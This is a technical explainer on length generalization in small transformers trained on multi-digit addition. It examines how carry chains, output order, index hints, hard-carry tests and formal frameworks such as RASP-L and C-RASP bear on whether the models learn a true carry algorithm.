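# Do Transformers That Add Longer Numbers Than They Were Trained On Use a True Carry Algorithm?

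## What a carry algorithm is, and why accuracy on random sums cannot reveal one

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. Researchers also train small transformers from scratch on a single task. Adding two whole numbers is a popular choice because a short program can generate unlimited examples and check every answer. These models usually become nearly perfect on numbers of the lengths they trained on. In early experiments they failed on longer numbers, but some later models correctly add numbers longer than any in their training data. This ability is called length generalization, or extrapolation.

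Someone who knows the school method can add numbers of any length, because the work is the same in every column. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) studies longer problems for this reason, since success on them "gives an indication of whether the model has learned the correct underlying algorithm". That success is not proof, because a much cruder rule that follows a carry for a few columns and then loses it also gets nearly every long sum right when the sums are random. High accuracy on random sums therefore cannot show which of the two a transformer has learned.

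### Addition, column by column

Write one number under the other and count the columns from the right, starting with 0 for the units. Let t(i) be the column sum, meaning the sum of the two digits in column i before any carry; let c(i) be the carry that comes into column i, and s(i) the answer digit. No carry comes into the units column, so c(0) = 0. Then

s(i) = the last digit of t(i) + c(i)

c(i+1) = 1 if t(i) + c(i) is 10 or more, and 0 otherwise.

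In school addition, the carry out of the last column becomes the leading digit of the answer. With two operands, no carry exceeds 1, since 9 + 9 + 1 = 19. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, write the same recurrence for any number of operands.

The procedure runs from right to left because each carry can depend on the one before it, but in most columns the incoming carry does not affect the outgoing one. If a column's two digits sum to 10 or more, the column produces a carry regardless of the incoming one. If they sum to 8 or less, it produces no carry, because an incoming carry can raise the total to at most 9. If they sum to exactly 9, the outgoing carry equals the incoming one, since 9 + 0 gives no carry and 9 + 1 gives one. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, label these three cases 1, 0 and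 U, for "uncertain".

It follows that a single column decides the carry into column i, namely the nearest lower column whose sum is not 9. If that column's sum is 10 or more, the carry is 1. If it is 8 or less, or if every lower column sums to 9, the carry is 0. The sum 347281 + 452753 = 800034 shows the rule at work:

| | 100,000s | 10,000s | 1,000s | 100s | 10s | 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
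| First number | 3 | 4 | 7 | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| Second number | 4 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Column sum | 7 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 13 | 4 |
| Effect on a carry | stops | passes on | passes on | passes on | creates | stops |
| Carry coming in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer digit | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 |

The tens column creates a carry, which passes through three columns that each sum to nine and turns the leading 7 into an 8. A carry chain is a carry that one column creates and consecutive columns summing to nine pass on. If the 8 in the tens place of the first number were a 3, the tens column would sum to 8, no carry would start, and the answer would be 799984. Changing that one digit near the right-hand end changes every answer digit from the tens upward.

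A program can work out carries without following the chain one column at a time. Quirke and colleagues combine two neighbouring labels with this rule: if the higher column's label is U, take the lower column's label, and otherwise keep the higher one. Applying the rule repeatedly gives the same result however the columns are grouped, so a machine can work on many stretches of a long number at once and then combine the results. Fast adding circuits in computer chips use the same property.

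A procedure should count as a true carry algorithm if it is one fixed computation that gives the right answer for operands of any length. The school method qualifies, but so does a direct search for the nearest column that does not sum to 9, so a transformer need not use the school method.

### The order of the answer digits

A language model handles text as a series of tokens, which in most of the addition experiments are single digits and symbols. In next-token prediction, the model computes the most likely next token from the text so far, appends it, and repeats. Attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current position. Each head scores the earlier tokens and copies a weighted mix of their information. Feed-forward layers then transform the information at each position separately. The number of layers is fixed, so the model has the same number of processing steps for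 every digit it writes, however long the sum is.

Forward output, the usual way of writing numbers, puts the most significant digit first. In the example above, the model must choose between 8 and 7 before writing anything else, and the choice depends on a column four places lower. In the worst case, the first digit depends on every digit of both operands. The rest of a chain is easier. Once the model has written 8 for a column that sums to 7, the output shows that a carry came in. The next column sums to 9, so that carry must have passed through it from below, and its digit is 0. The forward-addition program that Zhou and colleagues wrote for transformers uses this inference. The hard step is therefore at the top of each chain, where the model must resolve the whole run of nines at once.

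Reversed output, with the units digit first, removes that step. A column produced a carry exactly when its answer digit is smaller than its column sum. The proof takes two lines. Without an outgoing carry, s(i) = t(i) + c(i), which is at least t(i). With one, s(i) = t(i) + c(i) − 10, which is at most t(i) − 9. Hence

c(i+1) = 1 if s(i) < t(i), and 0 otherwise.

The four columns in the table that sent a carry on are the ones whose answer digit is smaller than the sum of their two digits (3 is smaller than 13 in one column, and 0 is smaller than 9 in the other three). Zhou and colleagues use an equivalent test in their program for reversed addition. It finds a carry from the previous column if that column's digits sum to more than 9, or if they sum to exactly 9 and the column's answer digit is 0.

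A model that writes the answer in reverse, ones digit first, can work out each carry from the column it has just finished. For each new answer digit, it needs five digits: the two operand digits in the new column, the two in the previous column, and the previous answer digit. A carry through fifty nines requires no more digits per step than a carry through one, because the previous answer digit already reflects any carry into its column.

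The model must also align the digits, which means finding the two operand digits that belong to the answer digit it is about to write. This is harder for a transformer than for a person working on paper, because the transformer receives the numbers in a single row instead of stacked in columns. Take two n-digit operands with the second directly before the equals sign. In reversed output, the answer digit for column i comes 2i + 2 tokens after the matching digit of the second operand and n + 3 + 2i tokens after the matching digit of the first, so the distances change with every column. In forward output, if the answer always has room for a leading digit, the distances are n + 2 and 2n + 3, which are constant within a sum but different for every length. A model that has only learned which distances go with the trained lengths will add the wrong digits together on a longer sum, even if it handles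 carries perfectly.

*Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (Shintani, 2026) describes a model that failed even though the carries had not changed. The small model, trained on all 10,000 two-digit sums with zero padding, answered 92% of them correctly. When the same sums were written with three digits, as 049+007 instead of 49+07, it answered fewer than 0.1% correctly. A wrong answer on a long sum is therefore weak evidence about carrying unless problems with digit position have been ruled out.

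### What random sums leave out

A right answer on a long random sum is also weak evidence of a carry algorithm, because an approximation could produce the same answer. Some approximations, which can be called limited-lookahead rules, track a carry through at most a fixed number of columns whose digits sum to nine and err on longer chains.

Such rules are easy to write by accident. For comparison with their transformer programs, Zhou and colleagues print a short Python version of school addition. Its last step computes the outgoing carry from the two operand digits without adding the incoming carry, so every carry stops at the first column whose digits sum to nine. For 555 + 446, the code returns 0901 instead of 1001. Quirke and colleagues quote the same wrong answer from an earlier one-layer transformer.

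Baeumel and colleagues study a related rule that looks only at the next lower column and guesses at random whether to carry when that column sums to 9. The rule gets the first digit of 147 + 293 right because the tens column sums to 13, which always produces a carry. In 147 + 255, the tens column sums to 9, so the rule has an even chance of writing 3 as the first digit of the answer, which is 402. They calculate 97.4% accuracy on the first digit by treating the 19 possible column sums, from 0 to 18, as equally likely. But if the digits are uniform, the sums are not equally likely. Ten of the hundred possible digit pairs sum to 9, so the rule still gets the first digit right 95% of the time, despite looking at only one lower column.

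A little more lookahead makes the errors almost vanish. Suppose a rule follows a carry across at most r nines and, when the run is longer, writes the digit as if no carry had come. It fails when a sum contains one carry-creating column with at least r + 1 nine-columns directly above it. The chance that two random digits create a carry is (b − 1)/(2b) in base b, as *Minimizing the number of carries in addition* (2012) notes, which in base 10 is 0.45. The chance that a column sums to 9 is 0.1. The pattern can start in n − r − 1 places in an n-digit sum, so the share of sums on which the rule fails is about

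(n − r − 1) × 0.45 × 0.1^(r+1).

The formula gives a slight overestimate because it counts a sum twice if the pattern occurs in it twice. The overestimate becomes serious when r is small and n is large. For 50 digits and r = 3, the formula gives 46 × 0.45 × 0.0001, or about 0.2%.

| Nines the rule can cross | Failures, random 10-digit sums | Failures, random 50-digit sums | Failures, random 100-digit sums | Failures when a carry must cross more nines than that |
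|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3% | 2.1% | 4.4% | 100% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 100% |
| 4 | 0.002% | 0.02% | 0.04% | 100% |

A model trained on random sums of up to 10 digits might settle on the rule in the middle row, a lookahead of three nines. It would err on only about one 10-digit training example in 3,700, so training would do little to correct it. On 100-digit sums, ten times the trained length, it would score 99.6% by exact match, the share of sums in which every answer digit is right. Most people would call that excellent length generalization, even though the model would get every sum wrong in which a carry has to cross four nines. A test of 1,000 random 50-digit sums would turn up two errors on average, and about one such test in eight would turn up none. Per-digit accuracy hides the failure even more, because the rule gets only about one digit in 20,000 wrong.

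Longer random sums are hardly better at distinguishing a carry algorithm from an approximation, because the difference shows only on long carry chains, and these remain rare. Heuberger and Prodinger's *Carry Propagation in Signed Digit Representations* reports Donald Knuth's result on an addition method that repeats a pass over the number until no carries remain. The number of passes depends on the longest chain, meaning a column that creates a carry followed by columns that sum to nine. For random n-digit decimal numbers, the average number of passes grows like the base-10 logarithm of n, so going from 100 digits to 1,000 adds only about one column to the longest expected chain.

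Chip designers have built limited-lookahead rules on purpose. In a speculative adder, each binary answer digit depends only on the previous k digits of the operands, which makes the circuit faster and nearly always right on random inputs. A second circuit detects chains of k or more and has the addition redone. Cilardo, in *A New Speculative Addition Architecture Suitable for Two's Complement Operations*, recorded the numbers that real cryptographic programs send to the adder and found that long chains were common. The usual binary code for a small negative number begins with a long row of ones, and adding a positive number to it often sends a carry through the entire row. On two of the four programs, an earlier speculative design for 128-bit numbers took 8% longer overall than an ordinary adder because it had to redo so many additions.

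In decimal addition, pairs of numbers that add up to a power of ten tend to form long carry chains. For example, 381 + 619 = 1000 has column sums of 9, 9 and 10, so the carry from the units column passes through both of the others. Such sums are fairly common in everyday life, where people often make up round totals, but rare among random numbers. A transformer has no second circuit to detect when a chain is longer than its lookahead.

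### Tests that can tell the difference

Testing on deliberately chosen sums avoids this problem. Zhou and colleagues use a hard-carry test, made of sums with the longest possible carry chain for their length, such as 381 + 619. They trained models up to various maximum lengths and tested them on 50-digit sums. To handle alignment, they used index hints, which are marker tokens placed beside the digits, with the same marker for the same place value in both operands and the answer. On random 50-digit sums, models with forward output and models with reversed output both extrapolated. On hard-carry sums, the reversed models still extrapolated, and most were perfect once the maximum training length exceeded 40 digits, but the forward models showed no extrapolation under the same training.

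Testing on a random held-out part of the data cannot reveal a carry algorithm either. Shintani built a lookup table that gives the answer digit and outgoing carry for each pair of digits and incoming carry. There are only 200 of these local facts, all of which appear in the two-digit sums. A table filled in from a random 80% of the two-digit sums answered the remaining 20% perfectly. When the split kept sustained carry propagation out of the table's data, its accuracy was zero. A random split tests whether the training set covers the local facts, which it always will with sums this short.

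*Mathematical Modeling of General Inaccurate Adders* (Kedem and Muntimadugu, 2016) analyses binary adders that sometimes miss a carry but never add a false one. It proves that the carry chains in a sum completely determine its error, provided that digits below a chain do not affect how the adder handles it and that swapping the operands changes nothing. A 64-bit adder has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible inputs but only 2,080 possible chains, one for each pair of starting and finishing positions. A trained transformer may well break both conditions, but a test set that contains every starting point and every length of chain, with varied digits around them, is still a much better test of carrying than the same number of random sums.

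Errors also help identify why a model fails. A limited-lookahead rule with r = 2, working each column separately, would answer the example in the table above with 700034. The carry would reach the second and third of the three nines but not the leading column, where the chain is longer than the lookahead, so the leading digit would be one too small and the other five correct. A model that has lost track of which digits line up would have no particular tendency to err in that column. Comparing sums of the same length with and without carry chains separates the two causes. If only the sums with chains go wrong, carrying is at fault; if both kinds do, the problem is probably elsewhere.

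### Looking inside the model

More than one mechanism can produce the same outward behaviour, so researchers also examine what happens inside models. A circuit is the set of attention heads and feed-forward layers that together carry out a computation. Researchers mainly use three tools to find one.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that tests whether a quantity can be read from a model's internal state. Baeumel and colleagues trained probes to read the tens and units digits of an answer from a model's state just before it wrote the hundreds digit. A successful probe shows that the information is present in an accessible form, but not that the model uses it, so evidence from probes is correlational.

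Ablation removes a component, or replaces its output with an average, to find out what the model can no longer do. This gives causal evidence, but when several heads perform the same function, removing any one of them may change nothing. Quirke and colleagues found this in models that both add and subtract, where a group of heads passed the borrow between columns although each head alone seemed almost dispensable.

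Activation patching copies an internal state from the model's run on one input into its run on another. Suppose two sums differ only in whether a low column creates a carry. If copying one component's state from the first run to the second changes only the answer digit that the carry should affect, and copying it between sums with the same carry changes nothing, then that component's state conveys the carry.

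The reversed-output shortcut can also be tested causally without examining the model's internals. An experimenter can plant a false digit in the answer so far and let the model continue. If the column sums to 9, a model that uses the shortcut should add a carry to the next digit after a planted 0 and no carry after a planted 9, regardless of the operands in lower columns. A model that recomputes the carry from the operands would not be affected by the planted digit. The column has to sum to 9 because, at other sums, two versions of the shortcut that always agree on correct answers can disagree on a false digit. If the column sums to 5, for example, a planted 3 meets the condition "answer digit smaller than column sum" but not the one in Zhou and colleagues' program. Zhou and colleagues ran this kind of test on models trained to count. They fed the models random sequences and checked whether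 each output was still the previous number plus one. It nearly always was, at both trained and longer lengths.

### Three claims, from weaker to stronger

"The model has learned to carry" can mean at least three things, and they need different evidence.

The most modest claim is that the model carries exactly at the trained lengths. This means it gives the right answer for any arrangement of columns whose digits sum to nine, as long as the numbers are no longer than those in training. Hard-carry tests at those lengths, with chains of every starting point and length, can support or refute this claim. Accuracy on random sums cannot, however close to 100% it is. Causal evidence that a low column's carry reaches the digits it should affect makes the case much stronger, because no test set can cover every sum, and there are ten billion sums of two five-digit numbers alone. But a model can carry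 exactly at every trained length and still have limited lookahead. In a 40-digit sum, a carry can cross at most 39 columns that sum to nine, so a rule that handles chains of up to 39 is exact at that length but fails on a chain of 40, an error that random 100-digit sums would almost never reveal.

A stronger claim is that the model uses the same internal computation on longer numbers as it does at the trained lengths. Correct answers on longer sums do not establish this, because the model might compute them differently. Even a complete circuit diagram does not establish it if every experiment behind the diagram used sums of one length. Testing the claim requires the same interventions on short and long inputs. If removing certain attention heads breaks carrying at 10 digits, removing them should also break it at 20, and patching the carry should have the same effect at both lengths. The test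 also requires a model that extrapolates, since otherwise there is no successful computation on longer numbers to compare.

The strongest claim is that the model contains a length-independent procedure. No finite number of tests can prove a statement about every length, so the evidence must include an account of the mechanism that implies correctness at any length. This account would have to explain how the model finds the right digits in a sum of any size and moves a carry through a chain of any size. It would also have to show that neither step relies on anything specific to the trained lengths, such as a table of distances or a maximum number of nines. Hard-carry tests well beyond the training range then serve as attempts to refute the claim. Zhou and colleagues do not expect any real model to perform perfectly at unlimited length, because numerical precision is finite and training is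 imperfect, and they allow that a model may learn a program that only approximates the target. They therefore present their theory as a prediction about behaviour. It predicts extrapolation when a short program in a transformer-like language called RASP-L solves the task, but leaves open whether a trained model's weights resemble that program.

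## Predictions from short transformer programs

A transformer applies a fixed number of layers to each token it writes, so it cannot, in a single step, run an ordinary program with a loop. In 2021 Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav designed RASP, a small programming language for the computations that fit inside those layers. Zhou and colleagues narrowed it to RASP-L (L for "learnable"). They conjectured that transformers tend to extrapolate on a task if a short RASP-L program solves it, and they wrote one program for each order of writing a sum's digits.

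### Programs without loops

A RASP program takes a sequence of any length and returns one of the same length. It is a list of operations with no loops or branching. Most operations work on each position separately, as a feed-forward layer does. One operation moves information between positions by imitating an attention head in two steps. The select step compares a "query" value at each position with the "key" values at that position and all earlier ones, using a yes-or-no test such as "equal to". The aggregate step averages the "values" stored at the positions that passed the test. For example, if the query is a marker and the test is equality, the operation finds the earlier copy of that marker and returns the value stored there.

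Each line of a program needs at most one transformer layer. The program returns a sequence whose last element is the next token. This token is added to the text, and the program runs again. The repetition acts as an outer loop, but only the text carries over from one run to the next.

RASP allows some operations that a transformer could hardly learn, so RASP-L restricts it. Ordinary values are 8-bit whole numbers, so every operation on single values can be written as a small lookup table. The rules for positions are stricter, and a program may check which of two positions comes first or step to the next or previous one, but it may not add two positions or halve one. Zhou and colleagues reason that position embeddings trained to support such arithmetic on 20 tokens have no natural extension to 50. RASP-L also extends RASP by letting the aggregate step return the largest or smallest selected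 value, so a program can find the first or last position that passes a test.

### The conjecture

The RASP-Generalization Conjecture concerns transformers that have learned their training data almost perfectly. It holds that such a model is likely to extrapolate under three conditions:

- **Realizability:** one transformer, with one setting of its weights, can compute the correct next token at every input length.
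- **Simplicity:** RASP-L can express this computation.
- **Diversity:** no shorter RASP-L program agrees with the task on the training distribution but disagrees outside it.

It is based on a toy model of learning in which a transformer tends to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits its training set.

Zhou and colleagues tested seven tasks. They wrote short programs for counting, sorting, finding the most common item in a list and copying a list without repeats, and models extrapolated on all four. They found no short program for addition, for copying with repeats or for parity, which asks whether a string contains an even number of 1s, and models failed to extrapolate on these three. The conjecture also predicted the effect of changing a task. Parity has a short program if the model writes down the running parity at each 1, with markers to keep its place. With that format, every model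 trained on strings of up to 40 bits was perfect on 50-bit strings.

The diversity condition is harder to apply to carrying. Random sums strictly satisfy it, because every carry chain has some chance of appearing and so no rule with limited lookahead fits the whole distribution. But such a rule may fail on very few training sums, and the conjecture doesn't specify how common those failures must be to affect what the model learns. Zhou and colleagues concede that they cannot say in advance which kinds of diversity a task needs, since finding the shortest program that fits a given training set is probably intractable.

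### Why plain addition has no simple program

The school method is easy to write in Python, and Zhou and colleagues print a version in which they mark each step that RASP-L forbids. The code halves the length of the input to find where the second number starts. It then loops over the columns from right to left and uses the loop variable to look up digits.

The loop and the right-to-left order make carrying difficult, but the position arithmetic is a more serious problem. In forward output, the distance back to the matching operand digits depends on the number of digits, n, so a program must subtract n from a position to find them. RASP-L can step back by one, and a program can repeat that step a fixed number of times, but this works for only one value of n. Reversed output has the same problem because its distances also vary.

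As predicted, models that had no help aligning the digits did no better than chance on sums only five tokens longer than those in training. Misaligned digits alone could explain this failure, so it is not evidence about carrying.

Index hints are markers placed before each digit, so 54 + 37 becomes a5b4 + a3b7. The model also writes a marker before each answer digit. The hints remove the need for position arithmetic, because the model can find a digit's partner by looking for the other copy of its marker and reading the next token. Transformers learn this find-and-copy operation easily, and interpretability researchers call the attention heads that perform it induction heads. Both numbers also get leading zeros, which make them equal in length and leave room for a final carry.

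### Two programs for carrying

Both addition programs start by matching markers and computing the column sum for every place. When the next token should be a digit, the newest token is the marker for that digit's column, and the program uses it to look up the column sum.

In reversed output, the previous answer digit is one token back and its column's marker is two tokens back. The program can therefore look up that column's sum too, then use the previous-column shortcut described earlier to test for a carry in three lines.

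The forward program needs ten lines for the same job, because when it writes the top digit of a chain, the answer does not yet contain anything below it. It solves the problem by counting. Going from left to right, it numbers the columns but skips those that sum to 9. For 347281 + 452753, with the extra leading zero, this gives:

| | Leading zero | 100,000s | 10,000s | 1,000s | 100s | 10s | 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
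| Column sum | 0 | 7 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 13 | 4 |
| Columns so far that do not sum to 9 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The tens column creates a carry, and its count is 3. The program subtracts one and searches for the first column with a count of 2, which is the hundred-thousands column, so the 7 there becomes an 8. Columns that sum to 9 do not raise the count, so a single search can cross a run of them of any length.

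Digits inside the run need a separate test, in which the program infers the carry from the answer digit it has just written.

Neither program limits the number of nines that a carry can cross, but the forward program requires more work before the transformer writes a digit. If each lookup takes one attention layer, the reversed program needs about three layers in sequence: one to attach markers to digits, one to pair the digits and one to fetch the column sums. The forward program needs about five, because it must also count columns, find where each carry ends up and check whether that column is the next one to be written. The models that Zhou and colleagues trained had six layers, enough for either program.

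### Random, hard and balanced carries

Each of these models had learned position embeddings and eight attention heads per layer. Training ran for 30,000 steps, with 64 windows of 512 tokens per step. Each window held several sums, shifted at random so that the model was trained at every position. The experimenters drew the lengths of the two numbers independently, from one digit up to a maximum. They made 20 runs for each maximum and tested the models on 50-digit sums.

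With index hints, models trained with either output order extrapolated on random sums, but only the reversed models did so on hard-carry sums. Reversed addition also took fewer training steps to learn, which fits the conjecture because its program is shorter. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the learned position embeddings with rotary ones, which encode relative distance and are common in large language models, extrapolation was worse across their tasks.

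A further experiment tested whether the forward result meant that these transformers cannot resolve a long run of nines in one step. The experimenters changed only the training data. For each sum, they first drew the length of the carry chain, with every length from zero to the length of the number equally likely, and then built the sum around it. After this "balanced carry" training, forward models extrapolated strongly on hard-carry sums as well.

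By a rough calculation, that change was large. With a maximum of 40 digits, a window holds about three sums, so a model sees around six million sums in training. Among that many random sums, a carry crosses seven or more columns that sum to 9 about four times, and nine or more almost never. If the hard-carry sums follow the pattern of 381 + 619, in which every column above the units sums to 9, the carry in a 50-digit example crosses 49 such columns. The forward models trained on random sums had therefore seen no carry chain close to those in the test, however long the numbers were.

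### From behaviour to mechanism

Zhou and colleagues call their conjecture "phenomenological", meaning that it concerns only behaviour, but their experiments narrow down what the models could be doing.

Limited lookahead seems to explain why the forward models trained on random sums failed on hard-carry sums. These models handled 50-digit random sums, which had the same markers and number of columns but shorter carry chains, so misaligned digits cannot easily explain the failure. Because the hard-carry test used only the longest possible chain, it does not show how many nines the models could carry across, or that the failure depended on the length of the sum. A model that had never seen a carry cross more than eight nines might well fail on a 20-digit hard-carry sum, although 20 digits is well within its training range. Plotting accuracy against chain length, for sums of trained and untrained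 lengths, would settle both points.

Balanced training rules out a short lookahead for the forward models that succeeded, but it is weaker evidence that they locate the nearest column that does not sum to 9. In a sum built like 381 + 619, a model could get the leading digit right by checking only that some column sums to 10 or more and none sums to 8 or less. That check fails on ordinary sums, and training would penalise a model that relied on it everywhere, but the hard-carry test alone cannot rule out its use as a special case. All hard-carry sums of this form also have nearly the same answer, a 1 followed by zeros, with only the last digit varying from 0 to 8. A stricter test would place long chains in the middle of a sum and include runs of nines that no carry enters.

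The reversed models' success is harder to interpret, because the previous-column shortcut makes a long chain no more difficult than a short one. The case that matters, a column that sums to 9 and has the answer digit 0, occurs in roughly one in twenty columns of a random sum, so it appears often in training. A reversed model can therefore pass the hard-carry test without tracking a carry across 49 columns internally. A model that uses the shortcut does have a carry rule that works at any length, but no experiment in the paper shows that the trained models use the shortcut. Planting a false answer digit, as described in the previous section, would test this directly.

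The shortcut also leaves one result unexplained. Five-digit sums already contain every combination of digits that it needs, yet most runs were not perfect on 50-digit hard-carry sums until they had trained on more than 40 digits. If the carry rule was in place early, something else must have caused the errors, such as difficulty matching markers over long distances or ending the output at the right point. The paper's counting models had a similar problem, as they kept adding one correctly beyond the trained lengths but sometimes ended the sequence too early. The paper does not separate these types of error for addition.

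The markers also limit how long the added numbers can be. In the printed program, they run downwards from −100, and 8-bit numbers stop at −128. Taken literally, that leaves 29 markers and so 29 columns. A larger set of markers raises the limit but does not remove it, so even an exact copy of the program would add numbers only up to the length its vocabulary allows.

### How many digits an answer digit depends on

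The conjecture ties extrapolation to program length. In *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers*, Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues (2025) instead tie it to the number of earlier tokens that determine the next one, which they call the sparsity, k. They argue that models extrapolate when k is small and stays constant as inputs get longer.

Their theorem concerns an idealized form of attention that scores whole sets of k tokens at once. In the data, k tokens determine the answer and all the others are random filler. The relevant tokens must also lie within a fixed distance of each other, and the maximum training length L must be at least four times that distance. Suppose the best function of this kind has average error δ. Then the function that does best on training inputs has average error at most

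η(L) · η(M) · L · M² · δ

on inputs of the longer length M. The factors η measure how evenly the data cover the places where the relevant tokens can stand. If δ is zero, the bound is zero as well. In addition, the relevant digits move further apart as the numbers grow, which breaks the fixed-distance condition. Golowich and colleagues show that an abstract version of position coupling, which gives digits of the same place value the same position number, can remove that condition.

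The idea fits most of the addition results. A reversed answer digit depends on five digits at any length. A forward digit can depend on all of them, but in a random sum the nearest lower column determines the carry nine times in ten, so a model would need to inspect only about 1.1 lower columns on average. In hard-carry sums, it would need to inspect 49. Golowich and colleagues found a similar failure in an experiment on parity, where special tokens marked which bits counted. Models trained on up to eight relevant bits, in inputs of 20 to 50 tokens, remained nearly perfect on inputs of up to 500 tokens. With more relevant bits than in training, accuracy fell rapidly, even at trained lengths. By analogy, forward models trained on random sums should fail on hard-carry sums even at trained lengths.

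Forward models trained with balanced carries succeeded on 50-digit hard-carry sums, even though the first digit of such a sum depends on all 50 columns, more than any training sum contained. A constant k may therefore be enough for extrapolation without being necessary. RASP-L accounts for this result better, because the forward program stays the same length however many columns it has to process.

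The theorem also guarantees only a low average error. Golowich and colleagues chose this weaker guarantee because real transformers err on worst-case inputs. It is compatible with limited lookahead, which has a very low average error on random sums.

### What C-RASP proves about addition

RASP-L lacks a complete formal definition, so nobody can prove that a task has no RASP-L program. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) bases its theory on C-RASP, a stricter language that Andy Yang and David Chiang had introduced. A C-RASP program counts how many earlier positions meet a condition, then adds, subtracts or compares the counts. The extended version can also use repeating patterns of positions, such as odd and even, and fixed short distances, such as "the token just before this one".

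The main theorem describes an idealized learner. For each window size n, the learner chooses a transformer with the lowest or nearly the lowest complexity among those that reproduce the target exactly on every input of up to n/2 tokens. Complexity includes the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights, and an extra penalty for position-based attention between distant tokens. If a C-RASP program solves the task, then beyond some window size every transformer the learner chooses is correct throughout its window. In the proof, bounded complexity limits the learner to finitely many algorithms. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some finite length, so once training covers all those lengths, only correct algorithms remain.

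This learner could never learn a rule with limited lookahead. A rule that carries across at most r nines gets some sum of r + 2 digits wrong, and the learner checks every sum of that length. A random training set may contain no such example, so the theorem assumes away the problem that makes carrying hard to learn from random data. Huang and colleagues note that it leaves out gradient descent and training on samples, and they don't estimate the length at which the guarantee begins.

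The guarantee does not extend to ordinary addition. Huang and colleagues prove that no C-RASP program can add n-digit numbers. Their proof uses the case of adding 0 to a number, which involves no carries and only requires copying the number. They show that in a transformer covered by their theorem, the second half of a text can receive only about log N bits of information from a first half of N tokens, whereas copying an arbitrary N-bit number requires N bits. Reversing the output does not help, since the reversed number contains the same amount of information. The obstacle is therefore finding the digits, as it was in RASP-L.

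Their experiment used binary addition without index hints or padding. They trained on sums of up to 50 symbols, counting both operands and the two signs, and tested on sums of 101 to 150. Their usual small models could not learn even the training lengths perfectly, so they used a 12-layer model. As the theory predicted, it did not extrapolate to the longer sums.

Another result from Huang and colleagues bears on carrying, although they did not present it that way. They study strings of the letters a, b and e, and ask whether the last letter other than e is b. Let b stand for a column that creates a carry, a for one that stops it and e for one that sums to 9. If the columns are ordered from lowest to highest, this is the same as asking whether the highest column produces a carry. They prove that no C-RASP program can solve this task, and transformers trained on strings of up to 50 letters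 failed to extrapolate to longer ones. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) connects the same limit to the persistent errors that earlier researchers saw on FlipFlop, a closely related memory task.

The RASP-L conjecture predicts the opposite here, because a program of only a few lines can use the maximum operation to find the last position that does not hold an e and then read the letter there. The models' failure therefore counts against the conjecture, unless long runs of e were too rare in training to meet its diversity condition.

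The order of the columns matters a great deal. When the highest column comes first, as in the prompts of Zhou and colleagues, a carry reaches the top if the first letter other than e is b. A C-RASP program can check this by counting the letters other than e and looking for a b at which the count is 1. Reversed output avoids the problem through the previous-column shortcut instead.

The proof about copying does not apply to index hints, because each marker appears only once in each number. The theorem does not cover addition with index hints either, because it concerns ever longer inputs over a fixed alphabet, and longer sums need more markers. A newer language, C\*-RASP, adds a way of matching tokens, and *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) extends the guarantee to it. According to *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026), the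 idealized learning models behind these guarantees can allow the vocabulary to grow with the inputs, as it does with index hints. A guarantee for addition would still require a C\*-RASP program for the whole procedure, including the carries.

Tests on simpler tasks have so far supported C-RASP's predictions. Huang and colleagues examined 17 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognize. They found C-RASP programs for 13 and proved that none exist for the other four. Models extrapolated to longer strings on the languages with programs. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026), models trained on strings of up to 200 symbols were tested on strings of up to 500. Across random seeds, accuracy stayed high for languages within C-RASP and fell with length for the others.

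The theory is weak at predicting how long training inputs must be. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that no computable formula can give a sufficient training length for C-RASP programs in general. A bound exists for a restricted version, equivalent to transformers with fixed numerical precision, but it grows exponentially. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls C-RASP the most predictive framework known, but describes these results as paradoxical because real transformers often extrapolate after training on quite short inputs. It obtains a polynomial bound by measuring strings in compressed form. None of these bounds explains why reversed addition needed training on numbers of about 40 digits to succeed at 50.

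## Why a correct procedure can still fail on longer inputs

Most of Zhou and colleagues' reversed-addition models made some errors on 50-digit hard-carry sums until they had trained on sums of more than 40 digits, although five-digit sums already contain every case their carry rule needs. The models may have learned a correct procedure but executed it less reliably as the numbers got longer. Such a degraded algorithm differs from a limited-lookahead rule, which gives wrong answers on long carry chains even when the model executes it perfectly. Attention, position codes, numerical precision and the number of digits to write can all cause degradation, and each should produce its own pattern of errors.

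### Attention spreads over more tokens

The softmax function turns an attention head's scores into weights by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total, so the weights add up to 1. Suppose the token that the head needs scores g points more than each of n competitors. Its weight is then

1 / (1 + n · e^(−g)).

Every competitor gets some weight, so each extra token takes a little from the target. With index hints, a sum uses about six tokens per column, since both operands and the answer each need a digit and a marker. Near the end of the answer, a head looking up one digit would give it these weights:

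| Score gap | 10-digit sum (60 competitors) | 50-digit sum (300) | 500-digit sum (3,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 87% | 57% | 12% |
| 9 | 99.3% | 96.4% | 73% |
| 12 | 99.96% | 99.8% | 98.2% |

To keep the attention weight on the right token constant, the gap between its score and the other tokens' scores must grow by 2.3 points for every tenfold increase in length. Training on 10-digit sums does little to widen a gap of 9, because that gap already puts more than 99% of the weight on the right token.

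Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026) observed this dilution in a trained model in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*. They trained a single attention head with rotary position codes to copy the token a fixed number of places back, using sequences of 8 to 16 tokens. On sequences of up to 48 tokens, its attention still peaked at the right distance in every run, but the peak shrank roughly as the formula predicts. When the task was to copy the token just before the last one, accuracy fell gradually from 100% to 83% as the sequences got longer.

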